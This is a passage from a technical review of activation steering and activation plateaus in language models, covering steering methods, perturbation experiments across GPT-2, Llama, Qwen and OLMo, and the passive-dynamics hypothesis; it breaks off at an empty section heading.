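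Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token's activation. The two alternatives, target and mirror steering, first compute $\rho$, the activation's projection onto the steering direction, and compare it with a classifier's boundary $m$ between, for example, honest and dishonest responses. If $\rho$ is above the boundary, they leave the activation unchanged. Otherwise, target steering moves the projection to $\mu_+ + \alpha\sigma_+$, where $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the projection's mean and standard deviation for honest responses. Mirror steering adds $2\alpha(m-\rho)$ to the projection, which at $\alpha=1$ reflects the activation across the boundary.

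The table gives the results for honesty in Llama at each method's best setting. The unsteered model scored 82% on MMLU.

| Method | Honesty (of 100) | Coherence (of 100) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | |
| Fixed | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 66% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 79% |

At these settings the methods produce almost equally coherent text, although fixed steering moves the average activation much further along the steering direction. In Qwen, at the fixed steering strength that worked best for honesty, responses lay about 50 standard deviations beyond the average honest response, yet the judge gave them 93 for coherence, compared with 94 without steering. These standard deviations are for averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do, so the shift would be fewer standard deviations if measured against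 single tokens. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that text becomes incoherent as soon as activations leave their usual range along the steering direction.

The alternatives' advantage more plausibly comes from leaving some tokens unchanged than from keeping activations normal. Target steering worked best for honesty at $\alpha=36$, which put each token it moved 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. The MMLU scores support this explanation. In Llama, activations on ordinary exam questions often fall below the honesty boundary, so target steering moved those tokens far as well, and lost 16 points. It lost only 4 when steering toward compassion, where this problem didn't arise. Mirror steering barely moves a token that is just below the boundary, and it lost about 3 points under honesty steering and almost none under compassion steering.

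### Following a curve instead of a straight line

A better-controlled experiment keeps the start and end of the push the same and changes only the route. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer to get one point for each day of the week. The seven points lie in order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve, a simple kind of manifold, through them.

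To steer from Monday to Thursday, the researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path between the two days' average activations, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. Along the fitted curve, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens received more probability than any single possible answer.

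The researchers measured how unnatural the outputs were by fitting a second curve, this time through the model's average answer distributions without steering. For each steered distribution $p$, they found the distance to the nearest distribution $q$ on that curve,

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i} ,$$

which is zero when the two are identical, and added it up along the path. They did the same for questions about months, letters and ages.

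| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line gave outputs 2.8 times as far from natural ones as the activation curve did. The researchers then ran the test in reverse. They chose a natural sequence of answer distributions and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent along the activation curve. For weekdays, they matched it with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The optimiser was not given the curve, although it searched only within 32 of the directions in which the activations vary most.

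This is the best evidence of the group that leaving the natural region causes unnatural output, because the model, the questions and the endpoints are the same for both routes. Exact matches with real prompts can't explain the difference, since the curve has infinitely many points and there are finitely many prompts, so nearly every point on the curve matches no prompt either. But unnatural output can still be coherent. A model that splits its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday does badly on this measure, yet either answer is a proper weekday. Only the probability that goes to unrelated tokens threatens fluency. The middle of the straight line also blends conflicting answers, which may matter as much as its being unfamiliar. Wurgaft and colleagues studied only the next token, for concepts with a known order, and left longer text and traits such as refusal and sycophancy to future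 work.

### Does it help to preserve the activation's length?

Adding a vector usually makes the activation longer, so another way to keep it normal is to restore its original length. The Angular Steering of Vu and Nguyen and the Spherical Steering of You, Deng and Chen both rotate the activation and keep its length fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether this helps. Let $\hat v$ be the steering vector and $\hat u$ the direction of the part of $h$ perpendicular to it, both scaled to length one. They replaced each activation with

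$$h' = \beta \lVert h\rVert \left(\gamma\, \hat v + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; \hat u\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ fixes the cosine with the steering vector, and $\beta$ changes the length but not the direction. At $\beta=1$ the length is unchanged. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered value, averaged over seven models and four datasets.

| Cosine $\gamma$ | Turn from perpendicular | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=1.1$ | $\beta=1.2$ |
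|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

An activation's angle matters far more than its length, but under strong steering, preserving the length was worse than letting it grow. At $\gamma=0.7$, the longest activations gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons, while the effect on the target concept barely changed. A 20% increase in length isn't trivial, since in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it is about 1.6 standard deviations of the natural variation during generation. Because only $\beta$ changes within a row, the result is causal, and it goes against the idea that staying closer to normal is always better. Even with longer activations, though, strong steering badly damages fluency, with perplexity at 83 times the normal value.

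Preserving the length of activations didn't always help. Aparin and Gaintseva found that when they added a fixed vector in the ordinary way, shrinking the activations back to their original length made little difference. Another method preserved length but rotated every token's activation by the same angle, and it did much worse at high strengths. How the steering is spread over the tokens therefore matters too.

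Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that at a fixed length, the steered concept crowds out information about the context. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first sublayer after the steering reads a normalised activation. Its contribution is therefore the same whatever $\beta$ is, and a longer activation only gives that contribution less weight. So part of the benefit may come from limiting how much later layers change the activation. If so, the later layers' response to very strong steering does more harm than good, which would be unexpected if they were mainly repairing the damage. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

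In another of their experiments, they held the activation's length and its cosine with the steering vector fixed, and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. This raised perplexity by a further 22% or so. Turning it toward a random direction raised perplexity by 15% to 21%, while turning it toward one of the directions in which natural activations vary most raised it by 32% to 43%. By the Mahalanobis measure, a step along a high-variance direction is less abnormal than an equal step in a random direction, yet it did more damage. These figures come from only two runs per type of direction. If they hold up, a likely reason is that the high-variance directions carry much of the information the model uses to predict the text, so even a statistically ordinary step along them can replace the right information with the wrong information.

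## Do small perturbations fade as they pass through the layers?

Small perturbations often fade, at least relative to the differences between natural activations. When researchers perturb a natural activation in an early layer, the activations in the last layers typically change little until the perturbation reaches a certain size, and then they change a lot. The range of perturbation sizes that cause little change is called an activation plateau. Researchers measure plateaus within a single forward pass on fixed text.

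### The first plateaus, in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran 10-token snippets of web text through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. They took the activation at the last token, just before the second layer, and turned it toward random directions while keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the change barely rose until the turn reached about 40 degrees. This flat stretch was missing when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

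Forty degrees is a large turn, since producing it by adding a perpendicular vector requires a vector 84% as long as the activation. Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory that predicts error correction, but they warned that the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unnatural inputs.

Part of the flatness also comes from the measure. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got a step-shaped KL curve even when they perturbed the activation right before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct anything. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a perturbation of size $t$ changes the score of token $w$ by $t\delta_w$, and let $P$ be the original distribution and $Q_t$ the new one. Then

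$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q_t) = \log\sum_w P(w)\,e^{t\delta_w} - t\sum_w P(w)\,\delta_w \;\approx\; \frac{t^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\delta).$$

The curve starts with zero slope for any network. Near the start, a perturbation a tenth as large has about a hundredth of the effect.

Giglemiani and colleagues therefore measured the plain distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations after the last layer. In GPT-2 small, this distance rises roughly linearly from the start and then jumps, so the plateau isn't flat by this measure. When they moved from one natural activation to another, the distance rose most steeply 52% of the way along on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

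They also tested whether an artificial activation has a plateau if it is built from parts like those of a natural one. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. A natural activation in GPT-2 small used about 21 features, and the strongest accounted for about half of the total. To make an artificial activation, the researchers replaced each feature with another that occurs about as often, at the same strength. In a more careful version, they also imitated the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

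They then pushed natural and artificial activations toward random ones and measured how far each could move before the last-layer distance passed a threshold. Natural activations could move furthest and the simple swaps least. The careful imitations could move only about as far as random points with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors can't explain this, because its reconstructions of natural activations still had plateaus. How far an activation can move seems to depend on which features occur together, not just on a few summary statistics.

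### Plateaus sharpen with training and size

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for the same effect in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved in a straight line from the activation $A$ of one prompt, taken after the first layer, to the activation $B$ of another. With $F$ standing for the rest of the network, they measured

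$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A)) \rVert$$

and plotted $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1.

The prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in" call for quite different continuations. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the curve for this pair stayed low, jumped, and levelled off again. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "dust" in place of "mist," it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two activations lie in separate stable regions, and that the second two probably share one. The second conclusion is weaker, because dividing by $d(1)$ hides the total amount of change, and the line would also be straight if there were no regions at all.

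The effect of training is clearer. Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. Models with random weights gave nearly straight curves, so the architecture alone doesn't produce stable regions. The jump became steeper with training and was steeper in larger models. A steeper average could mean that more pairs have a boundary between them, or that each boundary is sharper. To distinguish these, they mapped a flat slice through three natural activations in OLMo 7B and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the outputs of the three. The colours blended smoothly early in training, but later formed solid patches whose borders kept getting sharper.

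Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. That exception may not hold for the whole Gemma family, because *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models. These plateaus end sooner along some directions than others.

### Following an interpolation layer by layer

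Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim asked where in the network plateaus arise. Their *Activation Plateaus* (October 2025) studies GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers.

They start with two prompts that differ only in the last token. Attention only looks back, so the activations at all earlier positions are identical. If they take the last token's activation from the second prompt and put it into the first prompt's run, they get exactly the second prompt's output. (With the unrelated passages of Janiak and colleagues, the same swap leaves the second prompt's activation in the first prompt's context.)

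Next they interpolate between the two activations in small steps. They follow an arc instead of a straight line, because the middle of a straight line between two vectors is shorter than either end, and they let the length change gradually from one to the other. At each step they run the remaining layers and record the activation $x$ at some later layer. If $A$ and $B$ are the activations that the two original prompts produce at that later layer, the relative distance is

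$$d = \frac{\lVert x-A\rVert}{\lVert x-A\rVert + \lVert x-B\rVert}.$$

The value of $d$ is 0 at $A$, 1 at $B$, and one half when $x$ is equally far from both. It stays near 0 or near 1 on a plateau and climbs steeply between them at a boundary.

A low value of $d$ really does mean that $x$ is close to $A$, on the scale of the distance between $A$ and $B$. By the triangle inequality, $\lVert x-B\rVert$ is at most $\lVert x-A\rVert + \lVert A-B\rVert$, so for $d$ below one half

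$$\lVert x-A\rVert \le \frac{d}{1-2d}\,\lVert A-B\rVert .$$

At $d = 0.1$, $x$ is within an eighth of the distance between $A$ and $B$. A value of $d$ near one half is harder to interpret, because $x$ may be between the two or far from both.

Some prompt pairs gave plateaus and others gave fairly straight curves. Shinkle and Heimersheim focused on pairs with plateaus, so their results explain how plateaus form but not how common they are.

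When they interpolated at an early layer and recorded at successive later layers, the plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with each layer. When they instead recorded after the last layer and moved the interpolation later, the plateaus weakened. Both results suggest that plateaus depend on the number of layers between interpolation and recording. To check, they held that number fixed and moved both points through the network together. More layers in between still gave sharper plateaus, but early layers sharpened them more than the same number of late ones. Plateaus therefore build up gradually across layers, and no single layer produces them.

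### MLPs produce the plateaus

Attention could in principle create plateaus. Its softmax keeps a token's weight near zero while the token's score is well below the others, and near one once the score is well above them. A gradual change in the activation could then suddenly switch which token the head attends to.

Shinkle and Heimersheim tested this by freezing one type of sublayer at a time. At each layer, they replaced the sublayer's output with its average over all the interpolation steps. The plateaus changed only slightly when they froze attention, but disappeared completely when they froze the MLPs. In these examples, the plateaus depend on how the MLPs respond to the interpolation, and hardly at all on how attention responds.

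Normalisation was another possible explanation, since it discards the activation's length. GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and then rescales the vector. The researchers repeated the basic experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large in which another group had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation and fine-tuned the model to recover its performance. The curves were almost identical to those of the original model.

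This shows that a model can have plateaus without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm may still matter in models that have it. The MLPs may have taken over its role during fine-tuning. In the ordinary model, activations got shorter near the boundary, and a change of a given size rotates a short vector more than a long one. Normalisation therefore makes the model more sensitive where the output switches.

To see what the MLPs were doing, Shinkle and Heimersheim computed their Jacobians. The Jacobian of an MLP is the table of derivatives

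$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MLP}_i(h)}{\partial h_j},$$

which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input coordinate on each output coordinate. They summarised it by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This number spiked at the same interpolation steps where later activations were changing fastest. The MLPs were sensitive at the boundary and much less so on the plateaus.

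The spikes were narrower in deeper layers, but the earlier layers had already moved most of the interpolated points toward one end or the other, leaving few near the boundary. The narrowing therefore doesn't show that the deeper MLPs have sharper boundaries of their own. The summary also covers changes in every direction, while the interpolation moves in only one direction at a time.

Counting neurons gave a similar result. Each neuron in GPT-2's MLPs applies a function called GELU, whose output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. Per unit of distance travelled, moderately more neurons changed sign at the boundary than elsewhere. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023) found a related pattern in image classifiers, where training stretches the space around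 the borders between categories. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that plateau boundaries may likewise separate related meanings, but they didn't test this.

All of these tests, including the freezing test, which is the strongest evidence about the cause, used only GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Newer models mostly use RMSNorm and a different kind of MLP, in which one set of neurons multiplies the output of another. There is some support from newer models. Finlayson and colleagues write that they also observed feedforward layers to be mainly responsible, and they find barriers between pairs of natural activations in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

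### A toy example

A single number is enough to show how many gentle steps can add up to a plateau with a sharp edge. Take the rule

$$x \;\to\; \tanh(2x)$$

and apply it repeatedly. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

| Step | Start at 0.8 | Start at 0.2 | Start at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
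| 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 | −0.86 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

The starts at 0.2 and 0.8 both approach 0.96, although they are 0.6 apart. The start at −0.2 is only 0.4 from the one at 0.2, but it approaches −0.96. Every positive start approaches 0.96 and every negative start approaches −0.96, so the boundary is at zero.

The derivative of the rule is the toy version of the Jacobian:

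$$\frac{d}{dx}\tanh(2x) = 2\left(1-\tanh^2(2x)\right).$$

Each step doubles a tiny difference near zero. Near 0.96, each step multiplies a small deviation by about 0.17, which removes roughly five sixths of it.

The relative distance $d$ behaves as it does in GPT-2 Large. Let −0.8 and 0.8 stand for the two prompts, and −0.2 for a point between them. The point starts at $d = 0.375$, and $d$ falls to 0.05 after three steps and 0.002 after five. The slope at zero doubles with every step, so repeating the rule produces a sharp edge that no single step has.

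A perturbation can also grow before it fades. Starting points of 0.20 and 0.25 are 0.05 apart, but the gap widens to 0.087 after two steps before shrinking to 0.009 after four. Measuring only one layer after a perturbation could therefore give the wrong idea of whether it eventually fades.

### How a transformer differs

The toy model applies the same rule forever. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) points out that each transformer layer has its own weights, and that the sequence ends after 6 to about 100 layers. A point that one layer leaves in place may be moved by the next, and there is no long run in which activations could settle. Strictly speaking, then, an ordinary transformer has no attractors across its layers. We can only say that a particular stretch of layers brings some activations closer together.

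The toy model also replaces the old value at each step, while a transformer layer adds to it. To shrink a deviation as strongly as tanh does near 0.96, a layer would have to add a contribution that points opposite to the deviation and is 83% as long.

After a few steps, almost nothing about the toy model's starting point can be recovered except its sign. A language model that compressed its activations this completely couldn't distinguish between contexts in the same region. The sloping plateaus that Giglemiani and colleagues measured fit milder compression, which preserves some of the difference between activations.

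Some newer models reuse the same block of layers many times, which makes them more like the toy. Even in these models, perturbations don't always shrink. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added noise to several of them and tracked it through the iterations. The noise grew in designs the paper calls "carry loops" and shrank in "re-read loops".

### Do perturbations shrink in absolute terms?

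Relative distance can't show whether a perturbation shrinks. If a perturbation doubles in length while the distance between $A$ and $B$ grows tenfold, its size relative to that distance falls to a fifth of what it was, and the curve shows a plateau even though the perturbation has grown.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the embedding of a single token in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen, and measured the absolute length of the resulting perturbation. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. They got the same qualitative result in Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

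In the middle layers, the length of the perturbation was proportional to its initial length raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so halving the initial perturbation about halved the result. This relationship held down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. If the layers erased everything below some threshold, the smallest perturbations should have disappeared before reaching that limit. The result agrees with the linear rise that Giglemiani and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

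Jaca and colleagues also computed how each component responds to small changes. Both attention and the MLPs can amplify them, and in all but the first few layers the MLPs do so even for an average direction. Normalisation counteracts this. For a vector $x$ with $D$ coordinates, the Jacobian of RMSNorm (without its learned constants) is

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

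The bracket removes the part of a perturbation that points along $x$, and the factor in front shrinks the rest when $x$ is long. But the residual stream bypasses this step.

The finding that MLPs amplify perturbations doesn't necessarily contradict the freezing test, in which they produced the plateaus. A plateau requires the MLPs to respond less on the plateau than at the boundary. An MLP can also reduce a deviation by responding strongly in the opposite direction, and the size of the Jacobian doesn't show whether the response adds to the perturbation or cancels it.

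Training makes individual layers more sensitive in at least some directions. Farid tracked two small Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, from random weights to the end of training, and measured how much each layer stretched its most sensitive direction beyond the general growth of the activations. In the larger model, the typical stretch per layer rose from about 1.8 times to 8.8 times. Stretching across the whole network increased only modestly. The effects of the layers would multiply if each layer's most stretched direction lined up with the next layer's most sensitive one, but these directions became less aligned during training.

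In larger models, few directions dominate from end to end. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together, which gives the effect of a tiny early change on the final activation. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of the product say how strongly it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these the researchers computed an effective number of directions,

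$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

This measure would be 4,096 if Llama 3.1 8B stretched every direction equally, but it was 6.7. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training causes much of the narrowing.

This suggests a simple reason why random vectors often have so little effect. If exactly seven of 4,096 directions mattered, a random vector would have on average 0.17% of its squared length in those directions, so its component along them would be about 4% as long as the whole vector. The rest of the vector would have little influence on the final activation compared with an equal push along the sensitive directions. But the calculation holds only for tiny changes, and steering vectors are usually large enough to move an activation to a place where the Jacobians are different.

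Experiments with larger pushes also show some recovery. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) compared runs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without an added concept vector. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two runs returned toward 1, and their difference along the added vector shrank exponentially. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that perturbed activations in the base version of the model also returned close to their original positions, most reliably in the lower layers. But it measured those positions in a space with far fewer dimensions, which could hide differences in the dimensions left out.

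The rising cosine is weak evidence for correction, because activations grow from layer to layer, and that growth can raise the cosine even if the model corrects nothing. Suppose an added vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, so the cosine between the original and steered activations starts at 0.71. If later layers make the original activation ten times longer and leave the added vector unchanged, the cosine rises to 0.995.

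The shrinking difference along the original direction is better evidence, because later layers must be writing against the added vector. But the perturbation may still have left effects in other directions. A layer could read a vector that represents a concept, write its consequences in other directions and cancel the original. The measurement along the original direction would look the same if the layer had only removed an error.

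## What is the passive-dynamics hypothesis, and what has its main test found?

Activation plateaus concern changes to activations that were natural to begin with. The passive-dynamics hypothesis holds more broadly that a model's layers move almost any activation toward regions that give coherent text, and that this is why steered models still produce readable text. Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by comparing how three models process natural and artificial activations. They found clear differences between the two, and signs that the artificial ones become more natural as they pass through the network. The evidence that anything pulls the artificial activations back to a particular place is weaker.

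### The idea from biomechanics

"Passive dynamics" is a term from the study of movement. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) described two-legged machines that can walk down a shallow slope with no motor or controller. Once started, they settle into a steady gait much like a person's. Gravity supplies the energy, and the shape and weight of the legs keep the gait steady without a control system. *Passive propulsion in vortex wakes* (Beal, Hover and colleagues, 2006) showed that a dead trout can move upstream in the swirling water behind an obstacle, because the vortices bend its flexible body in a way that drives it forward.

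Finlayson and colleagues also give the example of a marionette. A puppeteer can make it move in a lifelike way with only a few strings because its joints rule out most other movements. In a language model, the steering vector would correspond to a crude tug on a string, and the layers would correspond to the joints.

"Passive" means that the model needs no separate mechanism for detecting a disturbance and responding to it. The layers still do all of the model's computing. This distinction is hard to test. Neurons in a feedforward layer that responded only to abnormal activations and cancelled them would look like a dedicated repair mechanism, but they would also be part of the ordinary forward pass. The experiments don't try to separate these cases and test only whether the layers correct activations at all.

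The walking machine repeats the same stride, so McGeer could calculate whether a small deviation shrinks from one stride to the next. If it does, the gait is stable. A transformer doesn't repeat a step like this, so the same calculation isn't available. The machine also needs a suitable slope and falls over if shoved hard enough. A model likewise fails when the steering vector is long enough.

### What the hypothesis predicts

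The hypothesis combines three claims: natural activations lie in special regions, which Finlayson and colleagues call attracting basins; the layers move other activations toward these regions; and activations in them lead to coherent text. The paper has no formal list of predictions, but the following ones come out of its argument:

- The layers should process a natural activation differently from an artificial one with similar statistics.
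- An artificial activation should come to resemble natural ones as it passes through more layers.
- The layers should compress the space around natural activations, compared with the space between them.
- Steering should change a model's behaviour by moving activations from one basin to another.

Finlayson and colleagues test the last prediction by steering models toward refusal and toward other languages. Most of the paper is about the other three, which concern the geometry of activation space. They call the work "largely exploratory," so the results are better read as a first description than as a test with criteria fixed in advance.

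### The sphere probe

To explore the space around an activation $x$, the researchers move it around a circle centred on the origin. They choose a direction $u$ of length one, perpendicular to $x$, and write $\hat x$ for $x$ scaled to length one. The circle is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x\rVert\,(\hat x\cos\theta + u\sin\theta).$$

The point at 0 degrees on the circle is the activation $x$. At 90 degrees it is a vector of the same length that points along $u$, and at 180 degrees it is $-x$. Adding a perpendicular steering vector as long as the activation gives the same direction as the point at 45 degrees, but moving along the circle keeps the length fixed.

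They then run every point through a block $f$ of one or more layers. The outputs form a closed curve,

$$\eta(\theta) = f(\gamma(\theta)),$$

and they measure two things along it. Norm growth is the factor by which the block changes the activation's length,

$$\frac{\lVert\eta(\theta)\rVert}{\lVert\gamma(\theta)\rVert},$$

so a value above 1 means that the activation got longer. Speed is how fast the output moves as the angle changes,

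$$\left\lVert\frac{d\eta}{d\theta}\right\rVert .$$

If a block added the same vector to every activation, the output would be the original circle, shifted, and the speed would be $\lVert x\rVert$ at every angle. Neighbouring points on the circle therefore end up closer together than they started where the speed is below $\lVert x\rVert$, and further apart where it is above. But Finlayson and colleagues mostly compare speeds at different angles with each other rather than with $\lVert x\rVert$, which is weaker evidence.

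Speed is low where the plateau curves of earlier experiments are flat, and high where they jump.

A two-dimensional version of the probe uses a sphere instead of a circle. It measures how much the block enlarges or shrinks a tiny patch of the surface. If the block turns the patch's two sides into vectors $a$ and $b$, the new area is

$$\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert b\rVert^2 - (a\cdot b)^2}.$$

A block can shrink a patch's area while stretching it in one direction. If the block doubles one side of a square patch and shrinks the other to a tenth of its length, with the sides still perpendicular, the area falls to a fifth of its original value, but perturbations along the doubled side grow.

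### Three kinds of artificial activation

The natural activations come from random positions in documents from FineWeb and The Pile, two large text collections. Finlayson and colleagues compare them with three kinds of synthetic activation, each a closer imitation of the natural ones than the last.

| Type | Recipe | What it shares with natural activations |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | Pick a random direction and a length from a normal distribution | The mean and variance of the lengths |
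| Shuffled | Take each coordinate from a different, randomly chosen natural activation | The mean and variance of every coordinate |
| Gaussian | Draw from a normal distribution fitted to natural activations | The mean and variance of every coordinate, and the correlations between coordinates |

In a shuffled activation, one coordinate may come from a token in a recipe and the next from a token in a court ruling. Each number is realistic by itself, but the combination isn't. Gaussian activations are harder to tell from natural ones, because they also reproduce which coordinates tend to rise and fall together. They still lack any structure that pairwise correlations don't capture, such as a rule that a certain feature appears only when two others do.

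The researchers ran the comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

### How much the layers lengthen an activation

When the researchers rotated a natural activation toward random directions, norm growth was modest near the activation and much higher further around the circle. They call the low stretch a norm-growth basin. It appeared in all three models at most layers, except early and late layers in some models. At several layers, growth was slightly higher at the natural activation itself than just to either side. In OLMo and at some layers of Qwen, there was also a smaller basin around the opposite point, $-x$.

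Part of this picture follows from the design of the probe. At 90 degrees, a random vector of the same length has completely replaced the natural activation. So the high growth around the basin is the growth of random vectors, and the basin means that natural activations grow less than random ones.

Symmetry also partly explains the position of the bump. A random direction $u$ is as likely as its opposite, so the expected growth is the same at angles $\theta$ and $-\theta$. A smooth curve with this symmetry must be flat at zero. Averaged over enough directions, any activation will therefore sit at a peak, at a trough or on a flat stretch, natural or not. The informative finding is that natural activations tend to sit at a peak.

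Shuffled and Gaussian activations fall in a basin, while norm-matched ones don't. However, the shuffled and Gaussian activations have no bump, except for a very small one in Qwen. Shuffling destroys the relations between coordinates, so realistic individual coordinates are apparently enough to put an activation in the basin. The basin is therefore a poor criterion for whether an activation is natural beyond its individual coordinates, and the bump is a better one.

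Growth at the activation itself also separates the groups. At many layers, synthetic activations get shorter while natural ones get longer. Finlayson and colleagues built a classifier that labels an activation as natural if its growth exceeds a threshold. They report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation has higher growth than a randomly chosen synthetic one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows the scores for Gaussian activations at some of the layers they tested.

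| Layer | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.618 | 0.765 |
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.808 | 0.621 |
| 11 | 0.789 | 0.893 | 0.923 |
| 16 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.690 |
| 18 | 0.983 | 0.954 | 0.740 |
| 21 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.830 |
| 26 | 0.869 | 0.935 | 0.965 |
| 31 | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.836 |
| 36 | – | – | 0.478 |

The best scores are 0.983 for Llama, 0.997 for OLMo and 0.965 for Qwen. With 128 activations of each kind, chance would typically move a useless classifier's score by about 0.04, so picking the best of 15 layers can't explain scores this high. But the separation disappears near the end of Llama and Qwen, and in Qwen it is also weak around layer 16, though some earlier and later layers do much better.

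Shuffled activations were usually easier to detect, with best scores of 1.000 in Llama, 0.990 in OLMo and 0.998 in Qwen. Even their scores were close to chance at the first layer of OLMo (0.525) and the last layer of Qwen (0.503).

These results confirm that in newer models, as Giglemiani and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small, an activation can have the mean and covariance of natural activations and still not behave like one. The results alone don't show correction. Training adjusts the layers to natural activations, so we would expect the layers to respond differently to almost anything else.

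### Why shrinking is a better sign of correction

The shrinking of synthetic activations is more interesting. If the layers add a contribution $c$ to an activation $x$, the new squared length is

$$\lVert x+c\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\,x\cdot c + \lVert c\rVert^2 ,$$

so the activation gets shorter only if

$$\cos(x,c) < -\frac{\lVert c\rVert}{2\lVert x\rVert}.$$

If the contribution is a fifth as long as the activation, the cosine between them must be below −0.1. For random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, that is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Finlayson and colleagues point out that this is very unlikely to happen by chance. The layers must therefore be systematically subtracting part of the existing activation.

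A Gaussian activation contains the average of natural activations plus an unusual deviation from it. A layer would correct the activation by cancelling the deviation. Cancelling some of the average instead would also shorten the activation, but would make it less natural, so the two can't be distinguished by length alone. Distinguishing them would require splitting $x$ into its average and its deviation and measuring the contribution's cosine with each.

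Later layers also depend less on an activation's length than on its direction, because they normalise their inputs. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) splits each feedforward output into a part along the residual stream, which changes only the stream's length (unless it is strong enough to reverse the stream's direction), and a perpendicular part, which turns the stream. In models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, keeping only the perpendicular part raised the language-modelling loss by 0.07 to 1.72, which multiplies perplexity by 1.07 to 5.6. Keeping only the part along the stream raised the loss by at least 7.19, which multiplies perplexity by more than 1,300 and is about as bad as removing the feedforward output altogether. Norm growth may therefore be a useful sign of how a layer responds to an activation, but the response that affects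 the text is mostly a change of direction.

### Do synthetic activations become natural?

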